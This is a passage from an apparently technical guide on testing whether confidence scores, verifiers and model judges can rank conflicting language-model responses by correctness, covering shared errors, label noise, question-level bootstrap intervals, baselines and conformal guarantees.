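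Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's usefulness by subtracting the model's original accuracy from the accuracy of the accepted responses. In the example, this gain is 35 percentage points without shared errors and 10 with them. In their experiments, models gained least from checking their own solutions and generally gained most when a model from a different family checked them. This was especially true of the strong reasoning models, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but 1% to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

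The chance that an accepted response is correct also depends on the difficulty of the question. If the model's accuracy is 5% instead of 40%, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, an accepted response has only a 19% chance of being correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found in practice that the more attempts a model needed before a verifier accepted one, the more often the accepted response was wrong. Language model judges also found fewer of these false acceptances than human experts did.

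### Why more samples stop helping

If a verifier never made mistakes, drawing more responses would keep improving the result until one was correct. With an imperfect verifier, more samples also provide more chances to accept a wrong response. Iyengar derives the accuracy of picking at random from the accepted responses among N samples, counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts none:

accuracy = c × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

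Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts a response and c is the chance that an accepted response is correct. As N grows, accuracy approaches c and goes no higher. For the 40% example, the formula gives:

| Samples | At least one is correct | Verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses | Verifier accepts 60% of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| 4 | 87% | 70% | 50% |
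| 10 | 99% | 75% | 50% |

At least one of ten samples is almost certainly correct, but the verifier with shared errors still picks a wrong one half the time.

The first row is below 40% because the verifier sometimes rejects the only correct response. Iyengar found a larger loss of this kind with a real verifier for software fixes. Accepting a single attempt only when the verifier's score was at least 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Someone who must submit one of two rejected responses should still submit the one with the higher score, since a rejected response can be correct.

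Iyengar measured the same limits with publicly released responses and verdicts. On 128 competition mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems given enough attempts, but a majority vote among its answers levelled off at about 43% correct. On another set of mathematics problems, eight models judged Llama 3.1 70B's answers. On average, they accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

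More judge calls therefore didn't help on those problems. Taking a majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and changed the accuracy of the selected answers by at most 0.3 points. The judges' disagreements were more useful on graduate-level science questions, where nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points when there were 64 candidates.

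The best verifier also changed with the subject. Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers, selected correct answers for 86–93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions, it reached about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

### Agreement between different models

One can ask another model to answer the question without seeing response A or B, then check which response matches its answer. This avoids the preferences for position and length that a model has when it judges the two responses directly.

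In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used the most common answer from a panel of models from different developers to choose among 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among Qwen's own answers and 30.0% when a single model scored those answers. On graduate-level science questions, the panel beat the majority vote by only 2.6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

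The large gain calls for caution. The panel's own answers were correct on 70% of the mathematics problems, while Qwen's 12 samples included a correct answer on only 56.7%, so the other models may have been better at these problems. The baselines are also oddly low. Qwen's majority vote got 33.3% on the four-option science questions, where random guessing would get 25%.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they learned from the same material. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the outputs of other models, so a mistake repeated in that material can end up in all of them. Models also tend to do badly on the same questions, even when they haven't learned the same mistake. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on individual mathematics problems, and on 38 of the 128 problems both models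 succeeded less than 5% of the time.

When models all get a question wrong, the same wrong answer is more misleading than different ones, because different answers at least reveal a disagreement. Liu found that every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of one set of mathematics problems, 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Some of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key, but where the models really are wrong, comparing their answers with each other will not expose the error.

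A calculation shows how much a third opinion can add. Suppose response A answers "ten", response B answers "nine", one of them is correct, and there is no other reason to prefer either. A different model then answers "ten". If that model is right 70% of the time on such questions, and 30% of its wrong answers match the wrong response, the chance that A is correct is

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.89

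If shared training data raises the proportion of matching wrong answers to 90%, the chance falls to 0.72. If the second model also finds these questions hard and is right only half the time, the chance falls to 0.53, and the third opinion provides almost no evidence about which response is correct.

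## Designing a test that would establish a ranking

Every method so far, from counting votes to asking a different model, ranks answers well in some settings and badly in others. Anyone who wants to rely on one has to test it on the model and the kind of question they have in mind. The steps are:

1. Write down the claim, including the model, the settings, the kind of question, the score, and the result that would count against it.
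2. Find questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and record how many questions this excludes.
3. Sample several responses to each question and score them.
4. Label the responses without looking at the scores.
5. Compute the within-question discrimination, W, with an interval that treats each question as one unit.
6. Compute W for simpler scores on the same pairs.
7. Repeat the test on new topics and after any update to the model.

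### Writing down the claim

"P(True) works" is too vague to test. A testable version is that P(True) ranks the correct response first in more than half of mixed pairs (one correct and one incorrect response) when a named model answers chemistry questions with numerical answers at a temperature of 0.7. The claim should also include the smallest share of mixed pairs ranked correctly, W, that would be useful. A W of 0.55 raises accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points when someone chooses between two responses, so a developer might decide in advance that anything lower is useless.

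A claim that one model's responses are more reliable than another's should state the settings used, because changing them changes the responses. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to make results less noisy. In one of his constructed examples with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises expected accuracy from 67% to 75%.

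A plan should fix the random seeds and the way the code breaks ties, because otherwise chance can affect the result even when the plan looks complete. Kirin fixed the analysis of the second set of logic questions before generating any data, but the code did not fix how it divided the questions into groups for tuning the probe. Kirin later tried 31 orderings. The 95% interval for what hidden states added across questions was above zero in 16 of them and included zero in the other 15. The same-question result stayed between 73% and 74%.

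### Finding questions with mixed results

Only questions with both correct and incorrect responses supply pairs, and a strong model may produce very few such questions. When Kirin sampled four responses to each of 2,000 school mathematics problems, only 93 problems supplied usable pairs, because about 95% of the model's responses were correct.

Sampling more responses per question makes it more likely that the sample includes both correct and incorrect ones to compare. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, two responses differ in correctness only 18% of the time, but ten responses include both correct and incorrect ones 65% of the time. Raising the temperature would also produce more errors, but the test would then measure the model at a different setting.

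The test report should include how many questions the model always got right, how many it always got wrong, and how many it got right only some of the time. If 200 of 500 questions are in the last group, the result applies to questions like those 200.

The sensitivity measure of Xia and colleagues doesn't require correctness labels, so testers can use it to rule out some scores before labeling any responses. If a score varies as much among responses that all conclude "ten" as it does between responses that conclude "ten" and responses that conclude "nine", it is probably not worth testing further.

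### Labelling exact answers

Labelling is easiest when a program can compare a short answer with a reference, but the program can mark an unfinished response wrong. In one of Kirin's tests, the model could write at most 224 tokens per mathematics problem, and 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the program could read were correct. The original procedure had wrongly marked 747 of 2,400 answers incorrect.

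The test should put responses that never state an answer in a separate category. If they are counted as wrong, a score can do well just by detecting unfinished text. When Kirin counted them as wrong, a probe picked a correct response from groups of four on 34 of 39 questions, while a rule using only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line succeeded on 35. In 26 of the groups, avoiding the response without a readable answer guaranteed a correct pick.

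Some responses state one answer and later state another, so the plan has to specify which one counts. On Kirin's first set of logic questions, using the first stated answer instead of the last changed 77 of 1,745 labels. But the AUROC of a language model trained to predict correctness from the text fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose from 0.758 to 0.777. The test had only 45 incorrect responses under the original labels, so a few changes could have a large effect.

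Whoever assigns the labels should not see the scores or know which response they favour. The label also must not affect the text being scored. Kirin at first cut off each mathematics response before the correct number appeared, to keep that number out of the probe's input. But the length of the text then depended on whether the response contained the correct number, which is nearly the same as the label.

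### Using a model as the grader

Free-text answers often need a person or another model to grade them, and a model grader makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates two rates on a set of responses that people have graded: how often the grader accepts correct responses and how often it rejects incorrect ones. It then uses these rates to correct the measured accuracy. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones, and it accepts 27% of all responses. The true accuracy is

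(0.27 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.20

In this example, 30% of the responses marked correct are wrong (0.08/0.27). A pair marked as one correct and one wrong response therefore often contains two wrong ones, which no score can rank by correctness.

Correcting W is harder because W depends on which responses the grader gets wrong as well as on how many. The simplest case is random error. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that are each wrong with probability e:

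measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

The formula is exact when half the responses are correct. On such questions, a W of 0.62 falls to 0.608 if 5% of labels are wrong and to 0.572 if 20% are. Label errors lower W more on easy questions. If the model is right 90% of the time and 5% of labels are wrong, about a third of the pairs labeled as one correct and one incorrect response are actually two correct or two incorrect responses, and a W of 0.62 falls to 0.58.

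Random grading errors only make a confidence score look weaker, but errors that share a cause with the score can make a useless score look good. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens with response length. Long responses have lower probability, and graders that measure word overlap with a short reference answer also tend to mark them down. Response probability therefore agrees with these graders whether or not long responses are wrong more often. In the paper's experiments, response length was competitive with genuine confidence scores under these graders, but it came last when language models did the grading.

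A model grader can cause the same problem if it also supplies the score. If the model has wrongly learned that BMW makes the Volvo B58 bus, it will give "BMW" a high P(True) and then mark that answer correct. A different model is a safer grader, though it may have learned the same error.

Santilli and colleagues compared their graders with human labels for 450 responses, with four people labeling each one, and recommend checking a grader against human labels before using it on a new task. The checked responses should be a random sample, because rechecking only the pairs counted as errors for the score can raise its measured accuracy but never lower it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in the human labels carry through to the estimates of the grader's accuracy.

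The plan also has to specify the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could improve a method's apparent rank by choosing a favourable grader. Across their question sets, the lowest token probability in a response ranked among the top three methods 12.5% of the time under the reference grading, but 50% of the time under the most favourable choice. Even answer length, used as a method, rose from 31% to 56%. When exact grading is impossible, they recommend calculating the result separately with several model graders and averaging. Using four graders roughly halved the variation that grading caused in the result.

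### Long responses that are partly right

Many long responses mix correct and incorrect claims, so a grader can split each response into claims and check them one at a time. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* uses such a split to score confidence in each claim by how many other sampled responses support it. Ranking two whole responses also requires choosing a rule for combining the judgements of their claims, and different rules can give different rankings.

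Suppose someone asks how to get to a concert in a village and back by train, and two responses each make ten claims. Response A makes one error, giving the time of the last train home as 23:40 instead of 22:40. Response B gives the right time for the last train but is slightly wrong about the fare, the platform and the length of the walk.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
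| Share of claims that are correct | 90% | 70% | A |
| Total error, with each error counting 1 | 1 | 3 | A |
| Total error, with the wrong train counting 10 | 10 | 3 | B |

B is better for anyone to whom the wrong train time matters more than the three small errors together, such as someone who has to get home that night. A is better for someone who is staying in the village and needs no train. These two readers can agree about every claim and still rank the responses in opposite orders. More fact-checking would not settle the ranking, because they need different things.

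Counting claims has other weaknesses. A response that makes two safe claims and leaves out the train times would score 100%. A response with 30 claims and three errors would score the same as A, despite having three times as many errors. The score also depends on how the grader splits sentences into claims, since "the 23:40 train from platform 2" could be one claim or two.

Some pairs of responses have a clear order. If A and B cover the same points, and B makes every error that A makes plus one more, A is better no matter how much each error counts. Researchers testing long responses can use only these pairs and report how many others they left out. If they include other pairs, they should state in their plan, before anyone grades a response, who the intended reader is and how much each kind of error counts. The result then applies only to readers with those needs.

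### Related examples and a fixed order

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two errors in the paper's first version. These errors show how misleading a faulty test of pairs can be. The task was to tell from a model's hidden states which of two replies a person had preferred. Preference differs from correctness, but the same errors would spoil a test of correctness.

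The first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a simple probe. Each pair of replies supplied two examples, the difference between their hidden states and the same difference with all the signs reversed. A random split put one example in the training data and the other in the test data. A probe of this design that classifies one correctly will always classify the other correctly, so the test partly repeated the training. Accuracy fell to 61.5% after Kirin kept each pair on one side of the split and fixed a smaller problem with the input text.

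This kind of leak can also lower a result. Another probe classified each reply separately, and for 74% of its test replies, the training data included the other reply from the same conversation, which had the opposite label. The probe therefore tended to give those test replies the wrong label. Correcting the leak raised its accuracy from 21.75%, far below chance, to 54.9%.

A leak of this sort would be especially damaging in a test that compares answers to the same question. If the training data includes a response to the primes question that concludes "ten" and is marked correct, a classifier can learn that "ten" is the answer. It can then rank every other response to that question perfectly without learning anything general about which responses are reliable. All responses to a question, and to reworded or translated versions of it, must therefore be on the same side of the split.

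The other error was in the order of the replies. Kirin had trained a larger scoring model to compare two replies, where a positive score meant that it favoured the first. The training used random order, but the test always showed the preferred reply first. Accuracy is 94.9% on that test, but falls to 19.2% when the preferred reply is always second.

The model had learned to add a bonus for being first, which averaged 1.26. Suppose the content of the replies is worth 0.5 in favour of the preferred one. If it comes first, the score is 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, which is the right choice. If it comes second, the score is −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which favours the other reply. Scoring both orders removes the bonus:

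preference for A over B = ½ × [score(A first) − score(B first)]

In the example, this is ½ × (1.76 − 0.76) = 0.5. Measured this way, the model's accuracy was 64.7%. Kirin had checked the effect of order in the first version by swapping some replies and confirming that the two scores moved in opposite directions. Adding the same bonus to every score doesn't change that pattern, so the check could not detect the bonus.

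Kirin also found that 649 of 8,000 test pairs had become identical, mostly because the software had cut off the ends of long conversations, where the replies differed. The second version of the paper had counted all these ties as errors. Giving them half credit raised the probe's accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

### Counting questions instead of pairs

Responses to the same question are not independent evidence, so a large number of pairs can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose each of 50 questions has five correct and five incorrect responses, which makes 1,250 mixed pairs. Suppose also that a score orders all the pairs within a question the same way, as agreement among samples does when there are only two answers. If it orders them correctly on 31 questions and incorrectly on the other 19, W is 0.62. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.65,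 but treating the questions as independent gives about 0.49 to 0.75, which includes the chance value of 0.5.

The bootstrap produces such an interval for any pattern of results:

1. Draw 50 questions at random from the 50, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the responses to each question drawn, and compute W.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

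If the bootstrap drew responses instead of questions, it would break up the groups of responses to the same question and make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a correction for repeated samples for the same reason. Questions can also come in groups. Miller found that on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the grouping. When questions are grouped by passage, the bootstrap should draw passages.

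The number of questions needed depends on how far W is from 0.5. For one independent pair per question, a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(W(1 − W))]² ÷ (W − 0.5)²

| True W | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | about 780 |
| 0.58 | about 300 |
| 0.62 | about 134 |
| 0.70 | about 47 |

These numbers cover only questions with mixed results. If the model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, finding 134 mixed questions takes about 740 questions with two responses each, or about 210 with ten.

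Using all the pairs from each question reduces the number of questions needed, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example about measuring accuracy, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, and sampling more can reduce it by at most two thirds. The limit for W depends on how much the score's performance varies between questions. A pilot study can estimate that variation, and a simulation based on the pilot can give the number of questions required.

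Testing many scores also increases the chance of a false success. If ten useless scores each have a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. The plan can name one main score or apply a correction. Under Holm's method, one of the options in *evalci*, the smallest of ten p-values must be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on, until one misses its threshold. That score and all those with larger p-values fail.

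### Scores to beat

A W above 0.5 shows that a score can rank answers, but a simpler score might do the same. The test should include at least these baselines:

| Baseline | What the new score might be doing instead |
|---|---|
| Length | Favouring long or short responses |
| Token certainty | Repeating what the output probabilities already show |
| Agreement among samples | Recognising the model's most common answer |
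| A reader of the text alone | Using something visible, such as an unfinished argument |

Running the calculation on a score that depends only on the question is a useful check, because any W other than 0.5 means the code contains an error.

Once several responses have been sampled, agreement among them is often the hardest baseline to beat. Kirin combined agreement with the length and certainty of the finished responses and facts about the question to decide which answers to withhold. Adding the probe of early reasoning made no measurable difference. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) tested a score based on how widely a response's hidden states spread across different directions. As the number of samples grew, majority voting improved, but picking the response with the highest score worked less well because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong response with an unusually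 high score.

A text baseline may need more than one text-only model. In Kirin's same-question test, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ranked only 62% of the pairs correctly. If that had been the only baseline, the hidden states would have seemed to contain much more information than the text. But a simple word counter, using only the text, did about as well as the probe of the hidden states.

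The combined predictor also needs to be checked to make sure it uses the surface features. Earlier versions of Kirin's paper compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of surface features, which left the surface features with almost no weight. The combined predictor was therefore practically the same as the probe alone. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states.

Comparing two scores on the same pairs is more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for models. If two models' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) For W, each bootstrap draw should compute both scores on the same questions and record the difference between them.

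Showing that a score beats a good baseline can take far more data than showing that it beats chance. Suppose the new score has a W of 0.62, the baseline, response length, has a W of 0.58, and exactly one of the two is right on 30% of pairs. With one pair per question, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 1,470 questions, eleven times as many as distinguishing 0.62 from chance.

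### New topics and updated models

A random split of one question set tests the score on more questions of the same kind. To find out whether a score works on new topics, a researcher has to leave whole topics out of training and tuning, then apply the score to them unchanged. Each topic should have its own result, because a good average can hide a topic on which the score favours wrong answers. This takes many questions, since 134 per topic means 670 for five topics.

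An updated model needs a new test, even on the same questions, because both the responses and their scores can change. When Kirin ran the same logic questions on a second version of the model and trained a new probe for it, the share of pairs ranked correctly was 15 points lower, with a 95% interval of 2 to 27. A weaker signal may not fully explain the drop, because only 47% of the second version's responses stated a final answer, and the two versions had mixed results on different questions.

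A score needs to be tested on the kind of responses people will use it to rank, even if it has already worked on other models. Kirin trained other probes to rank candidate answers from public datasets, and they worked almost as well as newly trained ones when moved unchanged to two related versions of the model. But in a small 16-question test, their AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48 for predicting which of the model's own sampled answers were correct.

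### Supported, refuted or unresolved

The smallest useful W, set in advance, makes it possible for a test to fail. With 0.55 as that value, the 95% interval answers two questions:

| 95% interval for W | Better than chance? | At least 0.55? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 to 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.51 to 0.54 | Yes | No |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | Unresolved | No |
| 0.46 to 0.67 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 0.40 to 0.48 | No | No |

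In the row for Kirin's second version of the model, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.67. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes 0.5. More questions could resolve it, provided the plan says when to stop collecting them. Adding questions until the interval excludes 0.5 would produce false positives too often.

A claim that a score improves on a baseline needs its own decision rule. In the preference study, Kirin compared a network that read both replies together with one that scored them separately. Under a rule fixed in advance, the first network had an advantage if the whole interval for its lead was above zero, and no advantage worth more than one point if the whole interval was below one. The first network led by 0.7 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.4. This met neither condition, so the comparison was unresolved.

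If a claim covers several topics and the upper limit for one topic is below the useful minimum, the broad claim is false. A narrower claim about the remaining topics may still be true, but its author chose those topics after seeing the results, so it needs a new test on new questions.

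## Judging a single pair of responses

Testing a ranking method on hundreds of questions gives its success rate, but someone with one prompt and two conflicting responses wants to know about that one case. Suppose a person asks a model when a village railway station closed, and response A gives 1962 while response B gives 1964. Without an answer key, the person can usually learn only how often a method has picked the right answer in similar cases.

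### The steps

1. Look for outside evidence.
2. If it doesn't settle the matter, find out whether anyone has tested a ranking score on this model and this kind of question.
3. If so, apply the score to both responses exactly as in the test.
4. State the result as a rate for a class of similar pairs.
5. If there is no such test, or the score ties, decline to rank.

Outside evidence comes first because it can settle the question or rule out both answers. A 1963 timetable that lists the station counts strongly against 1962, and a closure notice dated 1966 counts against both years. A check is less useful the more often it accepts wrong answers.

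The second step matters because a score that works in one setting can fail in a similar one. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3's confidence was well calibrated only in English, while the multilingual model Aya was overconfident in every language tested. A badly calibrated score can still rank answers, but a success rate measured in English would be a poor guide to the success rate on questions in Welsh.

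The test also has to consist of conflicting pairs. People mostly want a ranking when two responses disagree, and disagreement is more common on hard questions. A success rate measured on questions in general would probably be too high for these pairs.

Declining to rank A and B means that nobody has the evidence to order them, not that they are equally reliable.

### A ranking can hold when both answers are probably wrong

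Suppose a developer has graded 300 conflicting pairs from this model, each from a different question about railway history, and recorded which response had the higher P(True).

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scored response correct | 130 | 43% |
| Lower-scored response correct | 80 | 27% |
| Both wrong | 90 | 30% |

In the 210 pairs with exactly one correct response, the higher-scored response was correct 62% of the time (130/210). This matches the average that Taubenfeld and colleagues found for P(True) on mathematics and reasoning questions. The 30% of pairs with two wrong answers is an assumption for this example.

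If A has the higher P(True), the chance that A is correct is 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.43. The chance that B is correct is 0.70 × 0.38 = 0.27, and the chance that neither is correct is 0.30. A is the better candidate, but its chance of being correct is still below one half.

Both conclusions hold despite the uncertainty in the counts. The 95% interval for 130 out of 210 is about 55% to 68%, which is above the 50% expected from guessing. The interval for 130 out of 300 is about 38% to 49%, so the preferred response is probably correct less than half the time.

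For the preferred response to be correct more than half the time, the following must hold:

(1 − share of pairs with both wrong) × W > 0.5

Here W is the within-question discrimination on these pairs. If both responses are wrong in 30% of pairs, W has to be above 0.71 for the higher-scoring response to be right more often than not. With a W of 0.62, the same condition holds only if both responses are wrong in at most 19% of pairs. Deciding whether to believe the higher-scoring response therefore requires knowing how often both are wrong, as well as W. In this example, looking for a third answer may be more useful than improving the ranking of the first two.

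### Counting the same evidence twice

Several signals often favour the same response. Suppose most further samples also say 1962, P(True) is higher for A, and the model picks A when asked to judge the pair. Each of these signals has been right in 70% of past pairs with exactly one correct response, but together they are not necessarily three separate confirmations.

If each signal is right 70% of the time and they err independently, all three will be right in 34.3% of pairs (0.7³) and all three wrong in 2.7% (0.3³). When all three favour A, A is therefore correct 93% of the time (34.3/37). But all three come from one model, so if it has learned a wrong date, they can all be wrong together.

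Suppose the signals share a single verdict on 60% of pairs, and that this shared verdict is right 70% of the time. On the other 40% of pairs, the signals are independent. The table shows how much evidence their agreement provides.

| Relation between the signals | All three right | All three wrong | Chance A is correct when all favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.3% | 2.7% | 93% |
| Shared verdict on 60% of pairs | 55.7% | 19.1% | 74% |
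| Always the same verdict | 70% | 30% | 70% |

In the second case, the second and third signals together raise the chance from 70% to only 74%.

Real signals can overlap this much. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether agreement among samples could separate correct answers from errors when models had given the answers a probability of at least 95%. The AUROC was 0.535 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so agreement added almost nothing once the model was confident. These values are pooled, so they don't measure W.

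*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) sensibly requires a model's check of its own answer to add something to the signals already in the model's output. A combined score has to meet the same standard. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes one such score, BSDetector, which is a weighted average of agreement among samples and the model's own assessment of its answer. Averaging them is reasonable, but the combined score needs its own test because its success rate can't be worked out from those of its parts.

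The simplest way to avoid double counting is to treat the combination of signals as one piece of evidence. In the railway example, the developer would find the graded pairs on which all three signals favoured the same response and count how often that response was correct. This count already accounts for any overlap between the signals, whatever its cause.

Judges built on different models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, which were five open models each prompted in two ways. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. If n is the number of judges and r is that average correlation, then

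effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

For ten judges, this is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. The formula describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated. It doesn't mean that 3.5 independent judges would reach the same verdicts or have the same accuracy.

Three recent frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each judged 91% to 93% of one set of pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the formula they count as only 1.4 judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three frontier models was slightly more accurate than a majority vote of the mixed panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), so choosing judges only for their independence would be a mistake.

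Even a unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were all right on 290 of 1,000 items and all wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one item. If the judges chose the same wrong label as each other on all 51, a unanimous verdict was right 85% of the time (290/341). If they sometimes chose different wrong labels, the figure would be higher.

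### What nobody can guarantee for one prompt

The person asking about the station might want a guarantee for this exact prompt instead of a rate for similar prompts. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why such a guarantee isn't available without further assumptions.

In their example, a doctor uses data from earlier patients to predict that a new patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points. Marginal coverage of 95% means that such ranges contain the true result for 95% of patients on average. The ranges could all be wrong for patients under 25, as long as they do better for older patients. Conditional coverage is stricter and requires a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given that patient's age, symptoms and other recorded details.

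"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee must hold whatever the relation between those details and the outcome. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that a distribution-free method with conditional coverage must give ranges of infinite average length to almost every patient, except those whose exact details have a positive probability of recurring. For other patients, no finite set of earlier patients can rule out that the relation changes abruptly at their exact combination of details.

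Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to give every patient a 99.5% range. The ranges then miss for only 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss falls in one group with 10% of the patients, that group has a miss rate of 5%. But a 99.5% range can be much wider than a 95% one. Their main theorem shows that no method can do meaningfully better if the requirement covers every possible group of that size.

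When two responses conflict, the outcome for each is right or wrong, not a number. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) covers this case. The aim is an interval for the chance that a particular response is correct, and the interval only has to be valid on average over cases.

If no case occurs twice, graded examples can't distinguish between two hypothetical situations. In the first, every preferred response has a 43% chance of being correct. In the second, 43% of preferred responses are certain to be correct and the rest are certain to be wrong, but nothing in the graded examples reveals which new ones are which. A valid method must allow for the second situation, so its intervals for a response's chance of being correct must include 0 or 1 most of the time. By Barber's formula, 95% intervals in the first situation must have an average length of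 at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many examples are graded.

The second situation is realistic for language models. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that once the prompt and response are fixed, correctness may be fixed too, so the "probability" that the response is correct may be either 0 or 1.

There are two ways to get around the limits these theorems set. One is to observe the same case repeatedly, which anyone can do by resubmitting the railway question. But grading the responses requires knowing when the station closed, and someone who knows that doesn't need a ranking. The other is to make an assumption, such as that similar prompts have similar success rates. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several methods that obtain weaker or approximate guarantees, in some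 cases by adding assumptions. Assuming that similar prompts have similar success rates is risky for language models because changing one word can make a question much harder.

### What conformal methods guarantee instead

Conformal methods use graded examples to provide guarantees that hold on average over cases. They assume exchangeability, meaning the new case could just as well have appeared anywhere among the graded ones. In selective answering, the method accepts an answer if its score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. The guarantee covers the error rate among accepted answers.

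*SCOPE* applies this idea to a judge's verdicts on pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method averages the judge's two probabilities of preferring response A. If these are 0.9 with A first and 0.4 with A second, the average is 0.65, which is close enough to even that the method may abstain.

To set the threshold for a target error rate of 10%, the method adds 0.9 to a total for each wrong accepted verdict and subtracts 0.1 for each right one. It uses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With 100 accepted verdicts, nine errors give a total of 8.1 − 9.1 = −1, which just passes, and ten errors give zero, which fails. In the paper's tests, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 9.7% to 9.9%.

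Those tests counted a verdict as right if it matched a human preference, and left out ties. Someone who wants the preferred response to be correct needs correctness labels instead, and must count every pair with two wrong answers as an error. In the railway example, the preferred response is wrong in 57% of all pairs, so there may be no threshold that meets a 10% target.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use a similar rule for single answers but claim only that the error rate will meet the target as the number of graded examples grows. The standard theorem for a limited number of examples requires the total to move in only one direction as the threshold loosens. Here it can move in either direction, because a looser threshold can let in a right answer or a wrong one. *SCOPE* claims its guarantee for any number of examples, so a cautious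 user might treat its target as approximate.

With two small models and a target error rate of 15%, Lin and Dong's method had an average error rate of 14.3% on conversational questions and accepted 46% of answers. On medical questions, its average error rate was 13.8% and it accepted 59%. These averages are over many random divisions of the data into graded and new cases. With 1,000 graded examples, the error rate exceeded 15% in 13% of the divisions for conversational questions and 8% for medical ones. With 100 graded examples, it exceeded 15% in 26% and 20% of the divisions, respectively.

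A user who will calibrate a judge only once may want a guarantee that accounts for the chance of an unlucky set of examples. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers one. The user chooses the required rate of agreement with human annotators and the probability that the calibrated threshold achieves it. The rate covers all the verdicts the method accepts, so it can't certify the verdict on one pair.

### Extending the guarantee to many groups

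An average can hide large differences between kinds of question. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a score that is too low for questions about state capitals and too high for citations to theorems in functional analysis. The score can be perfectly calibrated overall if the two errors cancel out.

Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within each of many groups at once. The groups can overlap, so a question can count as both mathematics and high-school level. The basic algorithm has four steps:

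1. Round the scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For every combination of a group and a score, find the gap between the score and the share of responses that are correct.
3. Choose the combination with the largest value of (share of all responses) × gap², and shift its scores by the gap.
4. Repeat until all the remaining errors are small.

Suppose mathematics responses that score 0.8 are correct only 60% of the time. The algorithm lowers their scores to 0.6. This can make scores less calibrated in another group that contains some of the same responses, so the algorithm has to repeat its steps. Like Roth and Tolbert's process, this one must end because the corrections keep lowering the average squared error.

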